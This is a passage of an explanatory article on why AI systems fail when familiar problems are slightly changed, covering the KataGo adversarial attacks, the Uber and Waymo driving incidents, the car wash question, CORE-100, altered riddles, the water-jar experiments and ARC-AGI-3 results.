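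A model can also avoid learning a new task by converting it into a familiar one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did this when they wrote Python programs to generate code in obscure languages, and it was the right strategy.

### Superhuman Go programs in unusual positions

A model trained for a single task can also make this kind of mistake. The strongest programs for the board game Go, for example, have played far better than any human since about 2017. They learn mostly by playing against themselves, so their training data consists of positions that arise between strong players.

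In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opposing program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won most of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the attacker. Its most successful method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

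Groups of this shape are rare in games between good players, so KataGo's training probably included few of them. The losses were not irreducible error, since the rules and the board fully determine whether a group can survive. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which made the original attack less effective, but researchers then found new attacks that beat the retrained versions. A program's rating, like any error rate, applies only to the kind of cases used to measure it, which here are games against its usual opponents.

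### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Unusual situations arise naturally in road traffic. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

The system could classify a moving object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if unknown, "other". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the system responded to the woman.

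| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
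| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its class. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown something moving across the road, whatever its class. Uber later changed the system to keep them.

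The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds were left. Stopping the car from 43 mph at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 2.8 seconds. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to prevent violent reactions to false alarms.

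The uncertain classification was only one of the causes, and the rule that discarded earlier positions was ordinary programming. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB found that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the crash. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

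### School buses, closed lanes and floods

Driverless cars have become much more capable since then, but official records from 2025 and 2026 describe related failures. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, cars operated by the robotaxi company Waymo stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

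Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With that version, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way. The software had detected the bus but acted as though it were in a different, familiar situation, in which driving on is considerate.

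Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later incidents had another cause. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. This was a form of abstention, but the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

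Construction zones caused similar trouble. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which its cars entered closed sections of freeway. Six drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix, and seven drove between the cones that marked a lane closure near San Francisco. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, so some cases may not have been failures of recognition.

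A third recall involved a Waymo car that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This makes the cars less likely to meet a flood but doesn't improve how they respond to one.

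The recall reports don't show which decisions came from learned parameters and which followed written rules, so they are weaker evidence about learning than a controlled experiment. They also don't give the number of construction zones and school buses that the cars handled correctly.

Cummings argued in 2021 that handling ambiguous traffic situations, such as negotiating with another driver, would remain beyond machine learning for the foreseeable future. That prediction was too pessimistic, since the freeway recall alone covered 3,871 cars that can operate without a driver. Her doubt that adding examples of one situation after another would repair such systems has held up better. Waymo finished updating its software for construction zones in June 2026. In November three of its cars entered an active closure on another California freeway, and the state barred the company's driverless cars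 from all its freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall. It was still working on the remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

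## Why do models fail when a familiar problem is slightly changed?

Researchers can use written problems to test what a model would do if one detail were different, which accident reports rarely show. They take a familiar problem, change a detail so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. A model that keeps giving the old answer has probably inferred the wrong task from the prompt or relied on a shortcut, such as associating short distances with walking.

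### The car wash question

In February 2026 a question about washing a car spread on social media: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance is short.

In the largest early test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose "walk". The test used a service that the company Opper sells for connecting to many AI models. The article also promotes Opper's tools for improving answers, so the company had an interest in a striking result, but it published the data from every run.

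Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4, were right every time, and 33 were never right. The overall share of right answers hardly changed, from 11 of 53 (21%) in the first run to 106 of 530 (20%), although the article describes the new results as worse. The repeats mainly showed that most of the failures were consistent. A majority vote over the ten answers would have been right for only nine models.

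Some right answers came with reasoning that had nothing to do with the car. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving therefore pollutes less. In all ten repeats, it output the same argument but answered "walk".

The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said drive. Some of the others probably clicked without reading carefully, and the survey can't separate them from people who made the same mistake as the models.

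### Distance against purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models prefer one answer over the other. They used seven open models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, and read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling. Their score is

$$s=\log\frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})},$$

so a positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. A score of 2.2 means that the model prefers walking by about 9 to 1.

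The test covered three errands that require the car: washing it, filling its tank and replacing a flat tyre. Each errand was worded six ways, which gave 18 prompts per model. Six of the seven models together answered only 9 of their 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near and driving if it is far. If the models had treated the car's presence as a firm requirement, the car wash score would have stayed below zero at every distance. Instead it fell with distance, much as the coffee shop score did, and was lower by a roughly constant amount $\delta$:

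$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta.$$

Suppose a model's coffee shop score is 7 at 100 metres and 2 at 3 kilometres, and $\delta$ is −4. Its car wash score is then 3 at 100 metres, which favours walking by 20 to 1, and −2 at 3 kilometres, which favours driving by 7 to 1. The purpose of the trip does affect the score, but a short distance can outweigh it. The measured shifts for the car wash ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, which multiplies the odds of driving by between 7 and about 24,000. The six failing models still preferred walking at short distances, and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

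The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model and errand. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, so the better evidence is that the car wash curve falls at all, even though distance doesn't affect the right answer.

GPT-OSS-120B passed because it started with only a weak preference for walking. Its score was just 0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving. In Wunderlich's test, the same model was right only once in ten attempts. The two tests used different distances and wordings, and Wunderlich's required the model to give its reasoning, so passing one of them is little evidence that the model understands the problem.

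### Driving when there is no need to

A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to answer "drive" to any question of this kind. To test which, Li and colleagues changed the question so that the car was no longer needed. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" wasn't basing its answer on the need for the car.

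The CORE-100 benchmark consists of 100 such pairs, covering several kinds of unstated requirement. The two versions in each pair differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the action people prefer. Ten models answered each version seven times. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five of the models and for the people who checked the questions.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Average |
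|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 77 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96 | 90 | 93.3 |

A model that always chose the more cautious option would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, for an average of 50%. All ten models scored lower in the second column than in the first. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that never failed Wunderlich's question, had the best score of the ten when a requirement applied, but only the fourth-best average. An ordinary benchmark made up of trick questions would not reveal this, because a model that tends to treat questions as tricks would do well on it.

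The human figures are somewhat flattering, since Li and colleagues kept only questions on which these raters largely agreed.

The models also still failed most often when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. They were right 73% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models gave the correct answer, to drive, only 46% of the time on average.

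### Getting the model to state the goal

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested whether a better prompt would fix the car wash error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 attempts when it received only the question. When Jo told it to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right in 17 of 20.

The step where the model names the task seems to matter most. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Giving the model facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced only 6 right answers out of 20. Combining the four steps with those facts and further background information produced 20 out of 20.

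A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used the four-step prompt with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 right answers in 100 attempts. That is reliable for this one question, since a model with a 3% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. But Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the prompt and how much from the newer model.

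The same four steps worked much less well inside the prompt of more than 60 lines that Jo's interview-coaching product used. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. In one case it began with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked through the steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. Jo blames the prompt's instructions to give specifics first, saying they made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. This is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, and Jo didn't test the order separately.

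Jo also didn't include a version of the question in which walking was right, so a prompt that merely made the model more inclined to say "drive" would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues did test for this, using three general prompts on four models. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, a list of the conditions that the goal requires, and the steps or resources needed to reach it, respectively.

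The test measured how much more often a model chose the cautious option when the requirement applied than when it didn't. Only one of the 12 combinations produced an improvement that held up after correction for the number of comparisons. Asking DeepSeek-R1 for the steps or resources widened its gap by 4 points, but the same prompt narrowed GPT-OSS-120B's gap by about 6 points.

Another prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing, and it made their answers worse. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 chose the cautious option 31 points more often on questions with no requirement, while its accuracy on questions with a requirement barely changed. A test with only questions that had a requirement would have made the prompt look harmless.

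### Knowing the obstacle and ignoring it

Sometimes a model mentions the obstacle and still gives the wrong advice. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests also contain numbers that may prompt a calculation. A model passes if it points out the obstacle and doesn't produce a plan that ignores it.

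Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, passing 54.8% of the requests. Eight models passed fewer than 30%. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed 27.1%. It identified the problem in another 44.0% but carried out the request anyway. Models failed more often on requests with more distracting numbers.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly revised the requests until a strong model failed them, and kept those that exposed a failure. Every request also contains an obstacle, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model objects to a sensible plan.

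Wu and colleagues conclude that models usually have the relevant common sense but don't apply it. In cases where a model had failed, they asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, and the model could often explain it. But in these cases the model had already recognised the obstacle before going along with the request, so the result is much weaker evidence about requests where a model never mentioned the obstacle. Those made up 31.1% of the total even for Claude Opus 4.7.

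### Altered riddles and exam questions

The car wash question resembles an everyday question about distance. Other studies start from a specific puzzle that probably appears many times in models' training data. In one well-known riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet or using a bridge, because the river is frozen. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) moves the scene to a hot, rainy day, when a frozen river is no longer a sensible answer.

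Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 did best with 60%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54%. GPT-4o scored 30%, and the five small open models scored between 22% and 50%. Models often reproduced the original puzzle's solution, an error the researchers call phantom recall. Other models reached wrong answers by reasoning in needlessly elaborate ways.

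Adding instructions, for example not to make assumptions about missing information, raised the small models' scores by only 5 to 10 points. Even the best of them still failed more than 40% of the altered puzzles.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University made a similar change to medical exam questions in 2025. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models became less accurate. The drop ranged from about 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

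The altered exam is harder in one respect, because the test-taker has to rule out every other option, whereas recognising a familiar diagnosis was enough to answer the original question. Part of the fall in scores may therefore come from this extra work and not from repeating remembered answers. The much smaller fall for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that reasoning helps with the extra work.

### Changing only the numbers

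A stricter test changes only the numbers in a problem and keeps the method of solution the same. For example, if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is three, because Alice counts as well as her two sisters. For any numbers, the answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested four versions of this problem, all with numbers no greater than 7. In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another. If its accuracy were 50% on every version, the standard error for each would be about 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain such a large difference.

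A wrong method can give the right answer on some versions of the problem. With three brothers and two sisters, a model that repeated the number of brothers would correctly answer "three". Nezhurina and colleagues found accidental right answers like this among weak models and corrected their scores by hand. When the stronger models gave the right number, their written reasoning was right too.

Three control questions tested whether the models lacked a basic skill. One kept the description of the family but asked how many girls there were in total. The answer is the same as before, and finding it still requires counting Alice along with her sisters. Models did well on all three controls, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they failed when they had to work out how many sisters her brother had.

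On the versions with low accuracy, the most common answer was a wrong one, so a majority vote would not have helped.

An earlier and better-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024. Changing names and numbers in school mathematics problems usually lowered models' accuracy a little, while adding irrelevant clauses lowered it by up to 65%. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that strong models of that time, such as GPT-4o, handled the changed numbers well. GSM-Symbolic is therefore weak evidence that changing numbers alone makes strong models fail.

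### Unclear wording

Some wrong answers to the altered riddles may be reasonable readings of badly worded questions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised the wording when a model gave an unintended but valid answer, and they rewrote 43 of the more open-ended versions to limit the possible answers. In the rewritten river riddle, the model has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A bald dog has no fur to get wet, but many people would probably not find that solution obvious.

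The objection is much weaker against CORE-100. The benchmark included a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on the action and two other reviewers confirmed that only the intended fact had changed within each pair.

Ambiguity also can't explain why accuracy on the family problem depends on the numbers. Alice's brother might be a half-brother with other sisters, but that is equally possible in every version. Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote a version about male and female friends, with an added sentence to remove any ambiguity, and found similar swings in accuracy.

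### Too little reasoning

Li and colleagues' experiment with distances measured the models' preference before they could write any reasoning, so it doesn't show what the same models would choose after reasoning. Jo's 100 successes and the failures with the long prompt also came from a model with its extended reasoning switched off.

Some evidence suggests that distracting details affect accuracy even when models can write freely. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, 14 models wrote full answers to 19 questions, each in three versions with a strong, medium or weak distracting detail. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong detail and 84.3% with the weak one.

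Reasoning helps with altered riddles. Of the 149 versions, o3 and GPT-4o both solved 41, o3 alone solved 48, and GPT-4o alone solved 3. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. But o3 still failed 60 versions, so a lack of reasoning can't explain every error.

Reasoning models also had trouble with the family problem. DeepSeek-R1 got 97.3% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems but only 58.8% on the version about friends, and its score varied widely when the numbers changed. A smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning got 94.3% on the mathematics problems and 0.3% on the friends version. But two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% across three versions of the problem, with only small swings in their scores.

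CORE-100 tested models with their default reasoning settings, so its results still apply to ordinary use despite this objection. The models might do better with more reasoning.

### Training on the published question

Once a puzzle is famous, developers may train new models on it, deliberately or not. This makes a model's successes on the published version more doubtful than its failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the family problem, solved nearly all versions of it. But its accuracy fell sharply on a similar, then-unpublished problem that included both Alice and a brother called Bob.

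To see whether training on the problem could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the problem with both Alice and Bob. This shows that a model can learn to solve a published puzzle without learning to solve very similar ones, though it doesn't prove that Claude's training data included the problem.

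The same doubt applies to any model that answers the car wash question correctly after February 2026. CORE-100 is less open to it, because Li and colleagues finalised each set of questions before showing it to a model. A model that had learned to answer "drive" from the viral question would also lose points on the versions where nobody needs the car.

Training on the original riddles is the suspected cause of the errors on the altered ones, so it isn't an objection to the study. Because of that training, a model's near-perfect score on the 25 originals is weak evidence of its ability to solve riddles.

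### How long the failures last

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) examined how quickly such results go out of date. Queen and Zou took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, they fitted a trend and compared the effect expected in September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the effect remained. For example, if a change in wording originally lowered accuracy by 50 points and now lowers it by 8, 16% of the effect remains, so the finding has expired.

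By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had strengthened. The expired findings included those on miscounted letters and invented references, as well as five of the nine about reasoning. An expired finding may still hold for some models, because each finding was classified by the overall trend.

*New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*, states that the findings that expired lasted about 16 months on average. It adds that the analysis was not peer reviewed. The 16-month average excludes the 28 findings that had not expired, so the typical finding lasts longer.

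Another reason for caution is that Queen and Zou gave new models the same tests that the original papers had published. The family problem shows that a model can pass such a test and still fail a slightly different one, so some expired findings may describe weaknesses that developers have covered up rather than removed.

New puzzles avoid this problem. For *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from a website where hobbyists post problems for one another, and tested nine models on 255 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 74.8%. The set included 56 puzzles posted since 1 May 2026, after developers had stopped collecting training data for six of the nine models.

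All nine models did worse on these 56 puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The drops ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. All the models answered the same 56 puzzles, so the nine drops are not independent evidence that models rely on puzzles they have already read. If those puzzles happened to be harder, every score would fall. Accuracy also didn't decline steadily with the puzzles' date, since six of the models did better on puzzles from between 2021 and April 2026 than on older ones.

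The standard error of each difference is about 8 points, and only Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had differences more than twice that size. Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 have training data that runs into June 2026, so they could have learned from some of the new puzzles. Sonnet 5, which fell from 54.9% to 36.5%, is therefore the only model with a clear drop on puzzles it could not have seen in training. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell whether such drops occur because the models had already seen the old puzzles or because the new ones are harder.

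## Do people fail on unfamiliar problems in the same way?

People also find new puzzles harder than familiar ones, so a lower score on new puzzles doesn't distinguish models from people. Researchers have to compare the wrong answers as well as the scores to find out whether models reduce new problems to familiar ones in a way that people don't. Psychologists were studying people's tendency to do this long before language models existed.

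### A habit formed in a few minutes

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of experiments with water jars. Participants had to work out how to measure an exact amount of water with three jars of different sizes. In a typical problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

$$127-21-3-3=100.$$

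Luchins gave people several problems that could all be solved by B − A − 2C, then asked them to measure 20 units using jars A, B and C, which held 23, 49 and 3 units. The familiar method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 is 20, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring out 3 units is quicker, as Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* explains. Many participants missed this. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems of this kind used the long method.

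Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, repeated the experiment with 81 students and varied the amount of practice. After the practice problems, each student got two test problems that either a long or a short method could solve, then one that only the short method could solve.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both test problems | Solved the problem with only a short solution |
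|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups averaged only about 13 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline in both columns is unlikely to be due to chance. These results contradict Luchins's claim that practice beyond the first problem made no difference.

The last column is closer to models' mistakes. A student who uses the long method on a problem with two solutions still gets the right amount of water, and 79 of the 81 students answered both of those problems correctly. The long method gives a wrong answer only when the numbers don't fit it. For example, *Mind the Trap*, a later study with the same task, includes a problem with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6. The long method gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives 6. After 40 practice problems, fewer than half of Crooks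 and McNeil's students could solve a problem like this, although nearly all the students without practice could. Some of Luchins's participants said such a problem was impossible.

Using the long method when a shortcut would also work may not be a mistake. Shulman points out that someone who has practised the long method can finish in a few seconds, and that looking for a shortcut might take longer. If looking takes 10 seconds and a shortcut saves 15, looking saves time on average only if more than two thirds of the problems have a shortcut. A person who has just solved five problems without one has good reason to doubt that.

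People also tend to persist with the old method more when they are in a hurry. Shulman describes a 1950 experiment in which the participants with the least time to think before writing an answer used it most often. The evidence on whether real jars help is mixed. In *Einstellung defused* (the German word refers to this kind of mental set), people persisted less when they handled actual jars at a sink. But Luchins and his wife Edith had also tried real jars and liquid, with little success.

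*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for the same habit in GPT-4o and two Llama models, using worked mathematics problems in the prompt as practice. The examples raised accuracy but didn't change the number of steps the models took. Because the models needed several steps for problems that people can solve in one, the researchers conclude that the models have mental sets. This is weak evidence, because Luchins's experiments revealed a mental set by showing that practice changed the method people used, and practice apparently didn't change the models' method.

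### Riddles with the trick removed

Luchins's participants picked up their habit during the experiment, whereas a language model already has habits from its training text, which contains many well-known riddles and their solutions. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 30 riddles from the internet. They changed a few words in each riddle to remove the trick, so that a literal answer was enough.

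In one of the riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is just the next day. In another riddle, three girls share one umbrella without getting wet, and the solution is that it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but they have three umbrellas.

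Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people from Princeton University's research participant pool each answered six questions, three of each kind. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Original riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
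| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered versions, while people did much better on them. A single score on an equal mix of original and altered versions would have hidden this difference, because the models averaged 67.9% overall and the people 65.8%.

People and models also made different kinds of errors. Fascendini and colleagues classified each answer as literal or inventive. An inventive answer relied on a trick or an unusual reading. Inventive answers made up 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles. Literal answers made up 57.6% of people's errors on original riddles, so a large share of people's errors came from looking for a trick and not finding the right one.

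People and models both changed their approach to suit the question, but people did so more. People gave inventive answers to 63.3% of the original riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models.

To test whether memory was involved, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest, word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recitation quality multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. For a model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, that increase would lower the chance to about 43%.

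That is a modest effect, and memory can't be the whole explanation. Claude and Gemini reproduced the same share of the riddles, yet Claude got 34.6% of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86.0%. Gemini gave an inventive answer to only about 3% of the altered riddles. A model can therefore have memorised a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini also scored higher than the people on both kinds of question.

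Vision models make a similar mistake with pictures. Fascendini and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who showed models drawings resembling a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. The lines in his drawings really did differ in length, but the models still reported an illusion.

### How fair the riddle comparison is

Few people in the riddle study already knew the riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded the eight answers out of 600 where they did. The study therefore compared models that had often memorised the original riddle with people who hadn't. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say that the horse is called Monday. Luchins's results make this quite plausible, and the study doesn't rule it out.

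The people could also think for as long as they liked, whereas none of the models used extended reasoning. The gap might well be smaller for models that reason before answering, since OpenAI's o3 did much better than GPT-4o on altered puzzles. The participants came through a single university, so they may not be typical of the public.

A more general objection, that the altered questions are odd, explains only part of the result. Nobody would normally ask how it is possible to ride in on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, so a listener might reasonably look for a trick. But the people read the same words and rarely invented one, so the oddness of the questions doesn't explain why models invented tricks much more often.

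The scoring also involved some judgment. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but accepted others after finding that some questions had more than one valid answer. Under the one-answer rule, people scored 36.7% on the original riddles instead of 50.5%, and 77.4% on the altered ones. Under both rules, the models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, while people did better.

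Expecting a trick is a good policy if nearly every question that sounds like a riddle is one. Given the study's averages, the models would be more accurate overall than the people unless more than about 54% of the questions were altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues consider this argument and reply that, whatever one calls the behaviour, models don't check whether a problem's content calls for a trick. That is a fair description of what went wrong in most of the errors, but it is too strong as a statement about all models. The nine models took about half of the altered riddles literally, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly all of them that way.

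People have to learn this kind of flexibility too. Fascendini and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to distinguish questions that need an inventive answer from those that don't. Training on altered riddles might teach models the same distinction, but researchers would have to test whether models could apply it beyond riddles.

### Games without instructions

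Unlike riddles that look like familiar problems, ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn something it hasn't seen before. Each task in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

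The ARC designers wanted tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Knowledge from books is of little use because each task has its own rule and requires only basic concepts such as objects and counting. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, the designers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. Scores below 5% probably reflect chance or accidental matches.

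A fixed set of puzzles doesn't stay unfamiliar for long. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that even carefully built sets become easier as developers collect training data aimed at them. The third version therefore replaced the grids with hundreds of small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. In one maze game, the player has to deal with guards and moving patrols.

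The score depends on completing the levels and on how many actions a player needs compared with people. This is meant to measure how much experience a player needs to learn a game. A player who tries every possible move may eventually win but will get a low score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve every game, which doesn't mean that each person solved all of them. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it.

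When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. At that time, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggested that models had fundamental gaps in their ability to explore and adapt. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions that let it use more of OpenAI's own technology.

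### What a model remembers between moves

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from two harnesses, the programs that show the model the state of the game and carry out its actions. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

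| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
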